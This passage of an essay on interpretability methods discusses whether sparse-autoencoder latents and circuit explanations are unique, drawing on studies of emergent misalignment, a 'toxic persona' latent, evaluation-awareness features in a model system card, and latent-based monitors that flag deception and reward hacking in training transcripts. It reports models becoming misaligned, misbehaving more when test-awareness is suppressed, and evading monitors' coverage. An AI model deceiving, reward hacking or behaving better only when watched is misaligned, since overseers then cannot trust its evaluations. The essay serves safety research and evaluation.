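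The latent also worked as a detector, since the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. The team had ranked the latents using only the nine models trained on obviously incorrect answers or insecure code, so the models trained on subtly incorrect advice were a partial test on new cases. The latent's activation also rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment required 25 percent incorrect data for health advice and 75 percent for code. These results would hold for this SAE even if other SAEs had no such latent.

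Low activation of the toxic persona latent was less informative. Some models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data gave a few misaligned answers, although the latent was not very active in them. The researchers attribute these answers to general incoherence rather than emergent misalignment. They may be right, but anyone who relied on this latent alone would have missed the misaligned answers.

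The list of personas could change with another dictionary. Several of the ten latents relate to sarcasm, and their atoms are more similar to each other than random atoms are. A different SAE might merge them or split the toxic persona into several latents. The broader explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate various characters during pretraining and that fine-tuning made the bad ones more prominent. Some of the evidence for this doesn't come from the SAE. When the team used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to give bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

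OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses the same SAE to examine latents that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several related to helpful assistant personas, and steering experiments linked them to aligned behavior. We could therefore describe the fine-tuned model as having gained a toxic persona or as having lost a helpful one. These descriptions can both be true, but attributing the change to a single controlling feature leaves one of them out.

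### Choosing latents by their effect on an answer

A latent can become much more active after fine-tuning without causing the bad behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank latents by their estimated effect on what the model writes. Let L be the model's loss on a particular answer, g its gradient with respect to the activation x, and x̄ the average activation over many prompts. The score for atom d is

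−(gᵀd)(dᵀ(x − x̄)).

The score estimates how much less likely an answer would become if the activation's component along d were set to its average. The researchers compute the score for a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, take the difference, and average it over prompts.

They applied the method to two models. One was fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. The same latent ranked first for both. It responds to heated political writing, and they call it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than any other latent they tested for either behavior.

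The score doesn't use the encoder, so it depends on the direction d and not on the rest of the dictionary. The ranking does depend on the rest, because the candidates are the SAE's latents. Another SAE might not contain this direction, or might have separate latents for the two behaviors. The steering results would still hold, but the claim that "a single feature" drives both behaviors is relative to this dictionary.

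A further calculation could show whether the overlap between the behaviors depends on the SAE. The score of a unit vector d, averaged over tokens, is −dᵀMd, where M is the average of g(x − x̄)ᵀ. For a comparison between good and bad answers, g is the difference between the two gradients. The highest-scoring unit vector is the top eigenvector of −(M + Mᵀ)/2, which we can compute without a dictionary. If the eigenvectors for the two behaviors were close, the overlap wouldn't be an artifact of the SAE. With only 35 pairs, an eigenvector could easily fit noise, so it would need testing on new answers.

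### SAE features in system cards

Developers also use internal features in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that some features became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

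The behavioral result does not depend on the dictionary being unique, because steering with those vectors did change the model's behavior. This matters for safety because it suggests that ordinary evaluations may make the model look somewhat better than it is. The interpretation of the vectors needs more support, since a vector that reduces talk of being tested might also affect caution or suspicion, and a different decomposition might separate these. Anthropic also concluded that the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training". This is a claim about how a feature changed, so the amount of growth could differ under another dictionary.

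Researchers used SAE latents to search for problems during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The SAE came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". *Alignment Assessment (Part 2)*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated pipeline that sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which latents for deception, reward hacking and similar concepts reached the 99th percentile of their activation. The pipeline then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for concerning behavior.

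This use doesn't require a unique dictionary. The latents only select which transcripts to examine, and the transcripts provide the evidence of misbehavior. Another SAE would have flagged different transcripts, so it might have found other episodes and missed some of these. The pipeline can therefore show that a kind of misbehavior occurred, but it can't rule out other kinds.

### Many mechanisms for one small network

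Interpretability researchers also explain a network's behavior with circuits, parts of the network that carry out a particular computation. These explanations are not always unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every possible explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

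The first of the two common strategies tested was to list every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, then look for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labelings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places where the network might carry it out. The test for a candidate location is to copy its activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Testing only two algorithms produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

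As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match between an algorithm and a location. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

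The counts for the first strategy include many explanations that barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labelings of one circuit. In some, a particular neuron computes OR, and in others it copies its first input. These two gates differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens in this circuit because the inputs come from neurons that compute NAND and NOR. Merging the labelings that give every neuron the same value on every circuit input leaves six. Those six are incompatible, so it is still unclear how the circuit works. Interventions that force combinations the circuit doesn't normally produce could also distinguish some of the merged labelings.

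Some questions about mechanisms can be answered without choosing one explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models solve a task the same way without specifying what that way is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then compare how similar the activations are within and between the two groups of variants. A score near 1 means the groups are indistinguishable by this comparison.

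On a task that requires identifying which person in a sentence receives an object, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia model family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which parts of the models they could change. If several circuits explain each model equally well, choosing other circuits might produce different variants and a different score.

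### Do useful explanations need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their results, which is that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict and control a network, even if other explanations would work equally well. They mention a dispute over experiments that edit a subspace of a network's activations. Critics argued that such an edit can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and so give a misleading picture of the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still met the goals of prediction and control.

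Joshi and colleagues object that success in tests may not carry over to new situations. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In their view, success on a test task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal.

Two exact decompositions can differ on new data. Suppose one dictionary has atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has atoms (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both fit the three points from the first section exactly, and no test on those points could have revealed that the dictionaries differ on a new activation at (1, 0). The first represents it exactly, but the second needs a negative coefficient to do so.

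The pragmatic reply works well when people can check the result directly. A developer who wants to reduce misaligned answers can steer the model and count how many remain, and an auditor can read the transcripts that a latent flags. The reply works poorly for assurances that something is absent. A developer who treats a deception monitor's silence as reassurance usually has no independent way to find the cases it missed. Those cases matter most, and the monitor's usefulness on known cases is weak evidence about them.

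### What a report should state

Published papers often claim more than their methods support. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supports, though this result depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that would make its causal conclusions valid. They ask researchers to name those assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test them against.

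For claims based on an SAE, the most direct test is to train several more SAEs and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for relevant latents. The report should state what varied between runs, such as the random seed, the order of the data or the number of latents, and how often the latent reappeared. If ten refits all recover the latent, the true rate at which refits miss it could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Refits sample only the solutions that training tends to find, so they can refute an invariance claim but can't prove it.

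If individual latents change between runs but their span doesn't, the report should make its claim about the subspace they span. It should give the subspace's dimension, its overlap between refits compared with the overlap of random subspaces of the same dimension, and the effect of editing the whole subspace. It can include results for individual latents as examples of one possible basis.

Tests of a detector should use new data, with the latent and its threshold fixed beforehand. Comparing the detector with a linear classifier trained directly on the activations would show whether the SAE adds anything. A report on a monitor should also give its miss rate on known cases. If a monitor catches all of 60 known deceptive transcripts, its miss rate for that kind of deception is probably below 5 percent, but other kinds need their own tests.

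The wording of a claim should match the evidence. Other researchers can check the claim that "adding this vector at layer 20 increased deceptive answers on these prompts, and nine of ten refits contained an atom with a similar effect." "We found the model's deception feature" implies that the dictionary is unique.
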